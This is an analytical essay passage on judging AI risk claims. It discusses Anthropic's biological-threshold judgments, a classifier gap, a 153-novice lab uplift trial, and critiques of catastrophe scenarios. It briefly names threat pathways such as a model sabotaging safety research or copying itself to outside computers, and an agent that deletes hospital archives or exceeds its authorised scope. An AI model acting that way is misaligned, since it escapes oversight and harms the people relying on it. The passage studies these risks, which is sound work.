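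The other weak point is that some attackers may already have experts. In the June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore be below the threshold and still be dangerous. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and didn't rely on the CB-2 judgment alone.

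Anthropic openly makes the completeness claim about the danger that its models might work against people. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes eight pathways, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and argues under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient" that they cover the serious possibilities. This argument takes up about two of the report's 186 pages and rests mainly on Anthropic's own search for other pathways. Having the claim in writing is useful because critics can now try to name a serious pathway that it misses.

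Claims of safety can also fail because a safeguard wasn't working as assumed. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap at the time. It later revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still rated the risk no higher than "low". The discovery undermined the earlier assurance, which had assumed that the classifiers were working, but it gave no reason to stop using them.

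### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A simplified threat model for an attack with a known virus has five steps:

1. Somebody decides to cause an outbreak.
2. They get the materials and a place to work.
3. They carry out the laboratory work.
4. They release the virus in a way that lets it spread.
5. Doctors and governments fail to contain it.

AI might help an attacker at several of these steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the third. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction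 in a fully equipped laboratory. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people do worse. The AI group did better in the cell-growing task, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, though a difference of this size could be due to chance. The AI group also got further through the procedures and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked stages.

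So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that the AI group was 1.32 times as likely as the internet group to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with AI, with a plausible range from 46 to 155.

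The trial is still the best kind of evidence for this step, because people did the work with their hands. The same models had scored very well on written biology tests, and anyone relying on those scores would have expected them to help much more than they did. This weakens the argument for a precaution based on test scores alone.

The trial can't show that AI is safe in biology, even for the models involved. The laboratory and its equipment were already there, so the trial didn't test the second step. Participants did the tasks separately, and some tasks were simpler than real work. Because all the participants were novices, the results provide little evidence about CB-2, which concerns help for well-resourced teams.

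The results are weaker still as evidence about later models. AI models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a better model might not. Other difficulties, such as learning manual skills, may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Nobody can tell from this trial how much of the difficulty a 2026 model would remove. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

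Repeating the trial for every new model would be hard. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial's eight weeks, and the paper came out six months after the last session. A regulator who waited for a trial of each model would usually get results for one that its developer had already replaced.

### Exploration when challenged, evidence when cited

Many arguments about catastrophe scenarios are about which claim an author is making. Suppose someone publishes the health-service story, and a statistician objects that nobody knows how often agents delete archives. The author replies that it was only a thought experiment. A year later, a parliamentary committee cites the story as evidence for banning agents, and the author is pleased. The statistician's objection was irrelevant to a thought experiment, but it is a strong objection to using the story as evidence, and nobody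 has answered it.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk represents too few people's values. They consider a defence of this kind, that the field's scholars don't make decisions and are engaged in "simple intellectual exploration", and reply that these scholars have influence and want more of it. A report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks, Boris Johnson referred to the philosopher Toby Ord as British prime minister, and a think tank has passed on researchers' advice to the British government.

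This shows that the ideas reach policymakers, but not that any particular author changes their story to suit them. A text can end up being used differently without anyone being dishonest, as when a philosopher explores an idea, a think tank summarises it, and a minister reads only the summary. Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe, which by his definition includes permanent dystopia and collapse without recovery. Cremer and Kemp note that the media have repeatedly reported this as the chance of human extinction.

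Cremer and Kemp also object to how researchers rank dangers. To call something an existential risk, a researcher needs a story about how it could kill everyone or permanently ruin the future. That story is easier to complete for AI than for climate change, because there is less data to contradict it. They fear that a field that looks for one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much each danger adds to the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable societies are and how they might respond.

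They are right that a complete story is a poor basis for ranking risks, because it may show that something could happen but not how likely it is. But their argument doesn't show that AI should rank lower. A shortage of data may hide a large risk as easily as a small one, and having more data about climate change doesn't make it more dangerous.

Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, are more sympathetic to stories. They compare modern catastrophe scenarios with the ancient myth of the flood, in which one disaster threatens everyone and one man gets a warning. Slow damage from many causes makes a worse story and gets less attention. But Beard and Hobson don't think ideas are mistaken just because stories have shaped them. People use stories to make sense of the world, and researchers can write new ones that fit the evidence better.

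### Labelling the claims

One text may properly serve several purposes if its author labels the claims. The IPCC's climate reports, for example, keep projections for each scenario apart from findings about past warming, so readers can use the same report to explore possible futures and to learn what has already happened. Cremer and Kemp likewise ask researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, and to study how catastrophes happen separately from the question of which futures would be good.

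A labelled version of the health-service story might look like this:

| Passage | Label | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the old records. | Assumed for the story | An exercise for hospital staff |
| By day forty, nobody can restore them. | Follows from the backup schedule | A check of a hospital's own schedule |
| Agents sometimes exceed their authorised scope. | Observed at Hugging Face in July 2026 | A limit on what agents may do |
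| An agent could destroy the archive in other ways. | The list is incomplete | A search for more routes |

The text has no passage about probability, so nobody can cite it for one.

Labels don't always prevent misuse, as the IPCC's 1992 scenarios showed. A label can also become an excuse, as when an author writes fifty alarming pages and adds a line calling them only an illustration. Readers can judge how seriously an author takes such a label by whether the author corrects politicians who ignore it, and does so as readily with allies as with opponents.

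People who cite a scenario also have a responsibility, because they choose which claim to use. The committee that wants to ban agents could cite the labelled story as a reason to check permissions and backup schedules. To justify the ban, it would need evidence from other sources about how often agents delete archives and what hospitals would lose without the agents.
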